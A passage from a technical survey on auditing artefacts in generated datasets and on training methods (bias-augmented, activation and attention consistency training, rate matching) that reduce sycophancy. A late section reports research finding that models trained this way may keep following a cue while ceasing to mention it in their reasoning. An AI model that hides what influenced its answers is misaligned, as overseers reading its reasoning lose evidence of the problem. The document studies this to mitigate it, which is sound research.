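Most planting happens after pretraining, when the model has already learned a great deal. Wang and colleagues also planted their surname cue during pretraining, but they used small models and invented profiles. For released models such as GPT-5 they had no equivalent of ρ, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models were more confident when the names appeared together more often, even when the answer was wrong. This measure is only a rough substitute for ρ, because names can also appear together for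 reasons that make the answer correct.

In real training data, it may not be clear where a cue stops being legitimate. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers combine many datasets, each of which demonstrates a behaviour without specifying when it should stop. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave the same sum as the correction. Murray and colleagues traced failures of this kind in Tülu 3, an open model, to particular patterns in its training data, and removed data to test the cause. In closed models, they could find failures but could not directly observe which feature of the prompt had triggered them.

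## Finding artefacts in the generated data

Generated data can contain cues to the answers that nobody planted. These artefacts are patterns across many items, so judges and human auditors, who mostly read one item at a time, can pass every item and still miss them.

### Where artefacts come from

A program that fills in templates repeats its wording, and sometimes the wording depends on the answer. CLADDER, for example, generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. For one type of question, the answer is always "no" when the question is whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" when the question is whether it does *not*. A classifier can get all of these right by looking for the word "not".

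Language models tend to repeat certain patterns in the examples they write for each label. When prompted to write sentences that contradicted photo captions, GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

True and false items often differ in length when they have different writers. HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, pairs each correct answer with a false one that a language model wrote. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Editing can also add an artefact, as when Jaimes's edits left the neutral label under-represented.

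### Four tests

An audit can combine four tests:

1. Train a partial-input baseline, for example on hypotheses without premises or on answers without questions. If the missing part is necessary, the baseline should do no better than always guessing the most common label.
2. Train a simple classifier on a few surface features, such as length and the number of negations. Removing one feature at a time shows which of them give away the answer.
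3. Delete information that the task requires and run the model under test on what remains. Its accuracy should fall to the level of an informed guess.
4. Run the model on a sibling dataset, meaning one that tests the same skill but comes from a different generator.

A high score from either of the two classifiers means that a model could succeed on the data without doing the task, but the model under test may still be doing the task properly. The deletions and the sibling dataset test whether it is.

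When splitting the data to train a classifier, the builder should keep both halves of a matched pair on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier may recognise text it saw in training.

A partial-input baseline can miss artefacts that depend on how two parts of an item relate. For example, a classifier given only hypotheses cannot detect word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The baseline can also score well for a legitimate reason, since a language model may have learned that "watermelons grow in your stomach" is false and can reject it without the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) cites a case in which Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on answer options alone, reached 83% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of that score may come from factual knowledge. A classifier that only counts words and negations has no such knowledge, so its score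 is easier to interpret.

The sibling test can expose an artefact even when the ordinary test score is high. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a classifier on Urdu news articles that people had collected. The fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.93 on held-out articles from this collection, but it labelled 99.7% of a second collection as fake, although half of those articles were real. Both real and fake articles in the second collection averaged 160 to 170 words, so a classifier that treated long articles as fake would label nearly all of them fake. The collections also differed in subject matter, which may have contributed. A classifier trained on the second collection and tested on the first reached a macro F1 of 0.77.

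### Inference data written by language models

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) recreated part of SNLI with language models in place of crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the workers' instructions and a third of the original training premises. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, about 134,000 in all.

They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 96% of GPT-4's, 91% of Llama-2's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of those written by people. Guessing would score about 33%.

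Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, so poor labelling does not explain these scores. Checking label quality would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4 had both the most accurate labels of the three models and the most predictable hypotheses.

Many of the labels could be predicted from a few words. "Swimming" appeared about 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. These made up roughly a third of all GPT-4's contradictions. In the human data, the most frequent such word, "sleeping", appeared in only about 3% of the contradictions. A classifier that looked for ten words scored above 60% on each model's data but barely above chance on SNLI.

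Some of these words came from the prompt. The instructions included an example of a neutral hypothesis that began with "Someone", and Llama-2 used that word about 4,000 times, almost always in neutral hypotheses. Varying the examples between prompts can reduce this copying, but it would not remove patterns that come from the model itself.

### Why patterns in human data also work on GPT-4's

An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), gives the accuracy of each BERT classifier on every dataset, in percent:

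| Trained on hypotheses from | SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones. This is possible because GPT-4 and the crowd workers used similar strategies, but GPT-4 used them more consistently. Both tended to use general words for entailments, add motives to neutral hypotheses, and, for contradictions, choose an activity that could not happen at the same time as the one in the caption.

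Suppose a classifier has learned these habits and recognises one in a share s of the hypotheses. If it is right about those and guesses among three labels on the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/3.

On this simplified account, an accuracy of 72% implies that the people whose writing trained the classifier followed the habits in 58% of cases (s = 0.58), and an accuracy of 88% implies that the generator followed them in 82% (s = 0.82).

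The shared instructions and photo captions probably account for much of the similarity. GPT-4 may also have been trained on SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises, so direct copying is unlikely, but the model could still have learned the style. The human patterns did not work unusually well on Llama-2 or Mistral, so the result should not be extended to every model.

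A classifier trained on human data can therefore score well on model-written data and only appear to generalise. The classifier that scored 88% had never seen a premise. Measuring transfer this way requires two partial-input baselines, one trained on the original data and one on the new data, both tested on the new data.

Classifiers trained on model-written text also keep traces of it. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 200 queries to distinguish classifiers trained partly or wholly on such text from those trained on real text, with an average accuracy of 87%. They attribute this to patterns the classifiers had learned from the generated text.

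### An audit with six surface features

Namjoo and colleagues designed a cheaper audit for datasets of true and false answers. It measures six features of each answer:

- whether it starts with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- what share of it consists of hedges, such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the vocabulary is

A logistic regression then predicts from these features whether the answer is true. It never sees the question.

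The main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the features carry no usable information, and 1 means they separate true answers from false ones perfectly.

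AUC is more useful here than accuracy because a classifier cannot raise its AUC by always guessing the more common label. On OpenBookQA, where three of every four options are wrong, the classifier had an accuracy of 75% but an AUC of only 0.54.

Results for eight of the datasets show how much the problem varies:

| Dataset | Text that the classifier sees | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Answers to general questions | 0.973 |
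| MedHallu | Answers to medical questions | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers about common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 0.591 |
| VitaminC | Claims for fact checking | 0.550 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| RTE | Hypotheses | 0.500 |

The two datasets with the highest scores have false answers written by a language model. MedHallu takes its true answers from the conclusions in an existing medical dataset, so a classifier can separate true from false by recognising the writer. In HaluEval QA, the classifier gets nearly all its information from the length and regularity of the answers, and without those features its AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544. In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, so other differences matter too.

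Artefacts also spread when one dataset reuses examples from another. HaluBench, another benchmark for detecting made-up answers, has 14,900 test examples, of which 10,000 come directly from HaluEval QA. On those 10,000 examples, the six features reach an AUC of 0.971.

TruthfulQA is mostly human-written, and its main artefact is negation. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. This is partly legitimate, because the questions concern popular myths and the truth is often that nothing happens. But a model could score well by preferring negative answers, and would then do badly wherever the negative answer is false.

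A dataset can have a low AUC and still contain artefacts. The six features reach an AUC of only 0.591 on SNLI, but a classifier that uses words like "sleeping" can predict the label far better from the hypothesis alone.

### Pruning TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues then used the audit to clean TruthfulQA. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that contribute most to the artefact until the AUC falls to a chosen limit, which they set at 0.53.

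For each pair i and feature f, the program subtracts the false answer's value from the true answer's value and divides by the feature's standard deviation. Call this gap g(i, f). The program also calculates the average gap over all pairs and the weight β(f) that the logistic regression gives to the feature. The pair's score is

b(i) = Σ |β(f)| × |g(i, f)|,

summed only over features whose gap in that pair has the same sign as the average gap.

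Suppose true answers generally have more negations and are slightly longer, and the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length. In one pair, the true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negation but shorter than the false one. The pair's score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and length adds nothing because it goes against the general pattern. In another pair, the true answer has fewer negations but is 2 standard deviations longer, so the score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The program removes the higher-scoring pair first.

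The program works as follows:

1. Calculate the gaps, weights and scores for the current set.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is at or below the limit.
4. Go through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the limit. Continue until no more can return.

Refitting matters because each removal changes which features still predict the answer. A version that ranked the pairs once and removed them in that order never got below 0.583. The program can also remove more pairs than necessary, so it restores some of them. On TruthfulQA, it restored 89 pairs.

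The final set has 476 of the original 790 pairs. Its AUC is 0.528 (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557) and its accuracy is 52.2%.

### What pruning loses and misses

Pruning removed 40% of the test, unevenly across topics. It left one of the ten pairs on politics, three of the 16 on nutrition, and all 11 on confusion over location. A model's score on the smaller set is therefore a poor measure of how it handles political misconceptions. The smaller sample also makes confidence intervals about 29% wider, since √(790/476) is about 1.29.

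The ranking of 14 open models changed somewhat between the full and pruned tests, with a rank correlation of 0.915. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full test averaged 0.961, and 8% of the sets had a lower correlation than the pruned set. The difference may be chance, or some models may have benefited more than others from the artefact, in which case the change in ranking would be an improvement.

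The low AUC is calculated from the same six features the program used to choose the pairs, so it is not an independent check. The program cannot remove a pattern that the features do not measure, such as a favourite noun, or one that appears only when the answer is read with the question. The word lists for negation and hedging are also specific to English.

The same issue affects a comparison with AFLite, an older filter that removes items whose labels classifiers can predict from embeddings (numerical representations of a text). With 476 pairs left, AFLite's set had an AUC of 0.603 on the six features. Audit-Prune does better partly because it is designed to lower this AUC. AFLite may have removed patterns that the six features do not measure.

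Tests on new data give better evidence. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs in which the false answers were longer and contained the negations and hedges. They then trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full or the pruned TruthfulQA. Pruning raised accuracy on the new pairs for eight of the nine models, and five of the gains were statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 43% to 63% with SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, and from 27% to 45% with Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama classifier was still below chance, so pruning reduced its reliance on surface form but did not eliminate it.

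### Patterns in a program's questions

A program that generates a test from formal rules can produce new questions and calculate the answers, which seems to make the test less vulnerable to shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* examined whether this holds for CLADDER, using the benchmark's published program to generate 9,866 questions of ten types. Each question gives a short story, a causal structure and usually some probabilities, then asks something like whether a treatment would increase recovery.

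They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the text. These included its length, the presence of words such as "increase" and "decrease", and whether the first probability was larger than the second. The classifier answered 87% of the questions correctly.

Many questions about average treatment effects give the probability of an outcome without the treatment (p₁) and with it (p₂), then ask whether the treatment would increase or decrease the outcome. Comparing p₁ with p₂ and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease" gives nearly perfect accuracy, even when the question contains five other probabilities.

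The published code explains some of the other patterns. In one setting, the program gives the causes in each story a fixed direction, so recognising the story often reveals the answer. In another, it consistently reverses those directions, which leaves them just as predictable. The question type whose answer always depends on "not" includes a correlation that the program never uses to determine the answer.

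Language models can learn the patterns in generated data from examples. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 CLADDER questions, and above 94% after 16,000. A newly generated test set does not prevent models from using these patterns, because the same program generated both the training and test sets.

### Why an earlier audit missed them

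In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) audited 19 benchmarks, including CLADDER, by training logistic regressions on single words, pairs of neighbouring words and measures of readability. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* describes CLADDER as among the least exploitable of the 19.

The features probably explain the difference. Word counts don't show whether one probability is larger than another. Even with that comparison as a feature, a logistic regression would perform poorly, because the answer also depends on the question's wording. If p₂ is larger, the answer is "yes" when the question contains "increase" and "no" when it contains "decrease". Neither fact predicts the answer alone. A decision tree can represent the combination by splitting on one fact and then the other, but a logistic regression can't, because it only adds up a separate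 weight for each.

Both results can be correct, because CLADDER was hard to exploit with word counts but easy by comparing its numbers. An audit's features should include whatever the generator varies, which for a numerical test means the order, size and differences of the numbers.

### Do frontier models use these patterns?

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* concludes that frontier models probably score well on CLADDER because they learned its patterns in training. This is possible, since copies of the data have been public for years, but several of the study's own results fit the explanation poorly.

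The table compares the random forest with three models using reasoning, in percent correct:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias (the answer depends on "not") | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

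On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under fixed rules, the forest scores at chance while the language models score around 90%, so its patterns cannot explain their success. On collider-bias questions, the pattern gives the right answer every time, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol got many of them wrong. These questions should have been among the easiest for a model that had learned CLADDER's shortcuts. The models may have learned other patterns that the forest's features do not capture, but the study does not identify any.

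GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94.5% on the published set with reversed causal directions, almost the same as on the new questions. It therefore did not simply assume the usual direction for each story.

The results of the deletion tests can also be explained without artefacts. Removing the background conditions and the causal structure lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers regard this information as essential, but about a quarter of the questions ask only for an overall probability or a correlation, which can be determined from the numbers alone. For many of the others, when no causal structure is given, it is sensible to assume that nothing else affects both treatment and outcome, in which case comparing p₁ and p₂ is the correct calculation.

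Removing probabilities reduced accuracy more, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above 50%. The study's expected accuracy was 50%, which is too low when one of the two numbers remains. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and only p₂ is visible. The missing number is smaller with probability p₂, so the best guess is right with probability equal to the larger of p₂ and 1 − p₂, which averages 75%. Even when all the numbers are missing, general knowledge of the story may suggest an answer. A fairer deletion test would let the model reply that the question cannot be answered, and would compare its accuracy when forced to guess with that of the best possible guess.

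Deleting single tokens gives a stronger sign of unreliable reasoning. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but was almost always wrong after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question. These results appear to be from runs without reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 75% on this type of question without reasoning and 99% with it, so the instability may not apply to the models' best results.

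### The sibling test on CounterBench

For the sibling test, the researchers used the 1,200 questions in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Each question gives nonsense names to events that cause one another, then asks whether the last event would happen if an earlier one had not. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The researchers read this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not carry over. But the random forest reached 79.1%, and the open models fine-tuned on CLADDER reached 59% to 72%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have scored higher too. The researchers acknowledge that the commercial models do not seem to rely on the same features.

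The prompt is another problem, because the researchers asked the commercial models for a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with an ordinary prompt, 75.8% when told to set out the causal structure and reason through it, and 89.4% with detailed steps and worked examples. A model that scores 89% with guidance has some of the required ability, even if it doesn't use it by default. The worked examples may also have explained the test's conventions. In everyday English, "X causes Y" leaves open whether Y could happen without X, but the test needs a definite answer. GPT-5.5 remained at chance even with reasoning, which would fit a consistent misunderstanding of this kind.

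Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees 50% accuracy on a balanced test. A model that does this may be biased towards one answer or may read the question differently than intended. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish either from random guessing, but counting how often the model gives each answer would help.

The forest's 79.1% also means that CounterBench has artefacts of its own. Its questions contain no probabilities, so the forest had to use their wording and length. Chen and colleagues balanced "yes" and "no" within each category and difficulty level, but particular words can still predict the answer, so a sibling dataset needs the same audit as the original.

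The CLADDER study shows that a high score is weak evidence of causal reasoning when a random forest can reach 87%, but it does not establish how frontier models reach their scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing a model's accuracy on items that a simple classifier gets right with its accuracy on items the classifier gets wrong. A large difference would suggest that the model uses patterns similar to the classifier's, though the items may also differ in difficulty. The results were mixed across 44 models, and the researchers called their findings inconclusive.

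### Choosing a repair

Pruning keeps only original items, so nobody has to verify new text. It works when enough items go against the artefact. In the collection of 1,000 pizza and sushi reviews, 900 fit the pattern and 100 do not. Making the dish uninformative by pruning would leave only 200 reviews, the 100 exceptions and 100 that fit the pattern.

Rebalancing keeps all the reviews but gives each exception nine times the weight. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is an item's weight. Here it gives 1,800² / 9,000 = 360, so the weighted set is about as precise as 360 equally weighted reviews, compared with 200 after pruning. However, a mislabelled exception also counts nine times. Neither method can help if the data have no exceptions.

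Rewriting can create the missing combinations, but it may change the answers. When Namjoo and colleagues asked for false answers that contained negations, their first prompt often produced true ones. For example, a model asked to state the false claim that ostriches bury their heads in the sand might instead write that there is "no head-burying behavior", which is correct. They revised the prompt, and only 131 of the 240 generated pairs remained after they checked them and removed duplicates.

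Changing the generator is usually the best repair when the builder controls it, because it fixes every future item. The same model should write both the true and the false answers, under the same length limits. This may not be enough to remove the artefacts. Namjoo and colleagues had one model write both answers to new factual questions and told it to ignore surface features. Their six-feature classifier still picked the true answer in 59.5% of the 131 pairs when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and in 67.9% when trained on the pruned set.

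For a program like CLADDER, the builder can choose the direction of each cause at random and use the same wording for questions with different answers. The program should also generate cases in which the obvious comparison is wrong. Suppose 80% of treated patients have a severe illness, compared with 20% of untreated patients, and recovery rates are as follows:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
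| Mild illness | 90% | 80% |
| Severe illness | 40% | 30% |
| All patients | 50% | 70% |

The treatment raises recovery by 10 points in both severity groups, but treated patients do worse overall because more of them were severely ill. If severity is the only other factor, the correct answer is that the treatment helps. A model that compares the overall rates will get this wrong, so such questions can help tell whether a model is using this shortcut or the intended reasoning.

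*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* expresses doubt that such fixes can remove all of a generator's patterns. It recommends keeping the generator and its data private or, failing that, always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public data. Keeping them private makes the patterns harder to learn, but it also prevents outsiders from finding them. Reporting the simple model's score takes little work, and a builder can do it with any repair. After a repair, the builder should repeat the audit on newly generated items, using some features that the repair did not use.

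## Turning matched examples into training data

A builder with a checked set of matched pairs must still decide how to train on them. The training set can contain label-preserving pairs, label-flipping pairs or both. The target, the answer the model learns to give, can come from an answer key or from the model itself. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, can be computed from the model's outputs or from its internal activations.

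The builder also has to decide how much ordinary data to mix in, because training on edited examples alone can damage performance on everything else. Jaimes limited that damage by making half of the data ordinary examples. Some of the studies below also use equal parts, so a one-to-one mix is a reasonable starting point, though it hasn't been proven optimal.

### Using both kinds of pair

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, trained classifiers on both kinds of edit at once. For each text x, a program made a label-preserving version x⁺ by masking a few words that should not matter, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a label-flipping version x⁻. One part of the loss is the ordinary classification error. The other part compares distances d between the classifier's internal representations of the three texts:

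max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α)

This part of the loss is zero when the flipped text x⁻ is farther from the original than the preserved text x⁺ by at least the margin α. With a margin of 1 and distances of 0.4 to x⁺ and 0.9 to x⁻, it is 0.5. Training can reduce it by moving x⁺ closer to the original or x⁻ farther away.

The benefit depended on the task. In sexism detection, training on label-flipping pairs raised accuracy on label-flipping edits written by people from 49% to 88%, while training on random word edits, such as deletions and synonym swaps, lowered it to 38%. In sentiment classification, the pairs raised average accuracy over six test sets from 88.2% to 93.1%, but random word edits alone raised it to 91.5%, so most of that gain did not require label-flipping pairs.

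One weak point of the method is its test for which words should not matter. Bae and colleagues deleted one part of speech at a time and treated it as irrelevant if a trained classifier's accuracy hardly fell. A classifier that relies on the dish named in a restaurant review would lose accuracy if the nouns were deleted, so this test would count "pizza" as a word that matters.

### Correct answers as targets

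The simplest training target is the correct answer from an answer key. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on such targets, using generated prompts in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth.

Yang and colleagues did the same for retrieved documents. They took pairs from SURE in which an edit had changed whether the answer was correct. Each training item had a question, a right answer, a wrong answer, and the original and edited passages. Supervised fine-tuning taught Llama-3.1-8B to give the right answer with either passage. Preference training with DPO taught it to prefer the right answer to the wrong one with either passage. Both methods trained the model for two epochs on more than 30,000 examples.

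The table gives robustness rates in percent, first on their own benchmark, SIG_Wiki, and then on the questions with web documents.

| Edit | SIG_Wiki: untrained | Supervised | Preference | Web: untrained | Supervised | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| Source | 15.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Sentence order | 20.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
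| Format | 24.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Metadata | 94.0 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

SIG_Wiki contains only pairs that two models had failed, so the untrained model could gain up to 90 points on style there, but only 12.5 on the web documents.

The share of failures that training removed is a fairer comparison. Supervised training removed 96% of the style failures on SIG_Wiki but only 8% on the web documents, a gain of two pairs out of 200. Preference training removed 96% on SIG_Wiki and 56% on the web documents. How the pairs were selected explains the difference in points, but not why supervised training fixed so few failures on the web documents.

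Shared questions may be part of the reason. SIG_Wiki uses the same 1,000 questions as the rest of SURE's Wikipedia data, and Yang and colleagues don't describe a split that kept test questions out of training. The published failure rates for Llama-3.1-8B imply about 19,700 usable pairs, or about 39,000 training examples. If the training data came from this model's failures, using more than 30,000 of those examples left little room to set whole questions aside. Some test questions therefore probably also appeared in training, though this is unconfirmed.

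Overlap would matter because a model that has memorised who designed the Halden Bridge will answer correctly whatever the style of the passage. The web benchmark takes its questions from another dataset, so memorised answers would help much less there. Its documents are also longer and come from a different search engine, which may explain some of the gap.

Splitting the data by question before generating any edits can avoid the problem. The results should also include accuracy, because a robustness rate can rise when a model becomes consistently wrong. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy for the trained models.

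### The model's own answers as targets

Many requests have no single right answer, and writing a good response to each one is expensive. Consistency training takes its targets from the model instead. Chua and colleagues introduced one version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024):

1. Give the model a clean prompt x₀, such as a multiple-choice question, and save its response y.
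2. Add a cue, such as a user's preference for option A, to make a second prompt x.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce y in response to x.

The loss for one pair is

L = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the saved response. If y is the letter B and the cue has lowered its probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss is 1.20. It falls to 0.11 when the probability returns to 0.9. For a longer response, the loss adds up the same quantity over every token.

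### Matching what happens inside the model

Bias-augmented training leaves the model free to reach the saved response in any way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed activation consistency training, which makes the model process the prompt with the cue as it processes the clean one. It compares the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Let h(x) be these numbers for the model in training, at one layer and one token, and h₀(x₀) the corresponding numbers for the original model on the clean prompt. The loss is the average of

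‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

over all layers and matching tokens. It involves no response at all.

Training on every token made the models unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compared only the longest ending that the two prompts share. This ending includes the whole question if a hint comes before it, but hardly any tokens if the hint comes last.

Before any training, copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read prompts with a hint raised the rate at which it avoided the hinted answer from 49% to 86%. Activation training achieved less than half that gain, raising the rate to 64%. However, the copying covered the whole prompt, while training covered only the shared ending.

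Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the same idea to attention. A model has many attention heads, and for each token a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it draws on. Let P be these weights for the clean prompt and Q the weights for the prompt with the cue. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

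averaged over heads, layers and shared tokens. Here KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 0.69 when they have no overlap. If a head divides its weight equally between two words on the clean prompt but puts all of it on one of them when the cue is present, the divergence is 0.22.

On one sycophancy test, attention training cut measured cue-following to about 2% of the untrained level, averaged over five models. A variant that compares activations in the MLP blocks, the network's other main component, cut it to 19%. Both did substantially better than bias-augmented training. Activation training did best on another test, which used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. None of the methods worked on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic.

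Losses that compare prompts have little to compare when a problem develops during a conversation. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers for up to 20 turns, which made its replies sound increasingly distressed. Bias-augmented training nearly eliminated these replies, while all three internal methods made them more frequent.

### Results on Gemini, and targets that go out of date

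Irpan and colleagues trained models on questions in which the user prefers a wrong option, then tested them on MMLU questions with similar hints. The table shows how often the model did not choose the user's option and how accurate it was on MMLU without hints, both in percent.

| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids the hint | MMLU | Gemma 3 27B: avoids the hint | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
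| Bias-augmented | 89.2 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| Activation | 86.7 | 87.8 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Preference (DPO) | 73.0 | 89.6 | 72.5 | 82.9 |
| Responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.4 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 79.7 |

Gemini already gave few hinted answers, so there was little room for improvement. Bias-augmented training reduced their share from 14.0% to 10.8%. Some of these answers would occur even without the hint, because a model that gets about 10% of questions wrong, with its errors spread evenly over three wrong options, will choose the hinted answer by chance about 3% of the time. The gain from activation training was within the margin of error on Gemini, but on Gemma it was as large as the gain from bias-augmented training.

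Preference training paired the model's response to the clean prompt, as the preferred response, with its response to the hinted prompt, as the rejected one. This made Gemini more sycophantic. One possible reason is that Gemini usually resisted the hint, so many rejected responses may have been as good as the preferred ones.

Irpan and colleagues argue that self-generated targets avoid two problems with stored responses, which may reflect guidelines that the developer has since changed or come from a weaker model. The method avoids the first problem as long as the developer generates new targets for each new model, since a model's own saved responses also go out of date.

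The evidence for the second advantage is mixed. Training Gemini on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy by 24 points, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was much older and from another company, so its style may have contributed. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on MMLU after training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 85.4% after training on its own, with overlapping confidence intervals. Responses from a recent model may therefore preserve accuracy about as well as self-generated ones.

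Self-generated targets can also be wrong. When a model gets a question wrong without a hint, consistency training teaches it to give the same wrong answer with the hint, whereas an answer key would supply the right one.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

The saved response does not mention the cue, because the model generated it before the cue was added. Training on that response also makes mentions of the cue less likely. The model may then keep following the cue but stop reporting its influence, and anyone reading the model's reasoning would lose evidence of the problem.

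In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained both models with one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them with that cue and five others. For questions where adding the cue switched the model's answer to the suggested option, they measured the share of responses that mentioned the cue. Bias-augmented training substantially reduced this share in both models. Control models trained the same way but without cues in the prompts kept mentioning cues at close to the original rate.

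Because some answers switch by chance, this measure can fall even when the model is as open about the cue as before. Suppose 30 answers switch because of the cue and 10 by chance, and the model mentions the cue in 24 of the 30 and none of the 10. The share is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If training reduces the 30 to 5, the model mentions the cue in 4 of them, and 10 answers still switch by chance, the share falls to 4 out of 15, or 27%. Yet the model mentions the cue in 80% of the answers that switched because of it, both before and after training. This effect cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the untrained cues less often even though it switched to the suggested option about as often as before.

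Imran and colleagues propose rate matching as an alternative. It trains on how often the model follows the cue and leaves the wording of the response free. The model answers each question N times with the cue and N times without it. Let T be 1 if a response chooses the suggested option and 0 if it does not, and let p be the average of T with the cue and p₀ the average without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

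r = −(p − p₀)(T − p).

If the model chooses the suggested option in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, p − p₀ is 0.35. A response that chooses the option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that do not choose the option more likely, and the rewards shrink to zero as the two rates approach each other.

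Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned the five untrained cues. It did reduce mentions of the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for bias-augmented training, but it used far more computation per question because the model had to write 256 responses to each one, or 16,384 in all.

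### When the reference answer has the same fault

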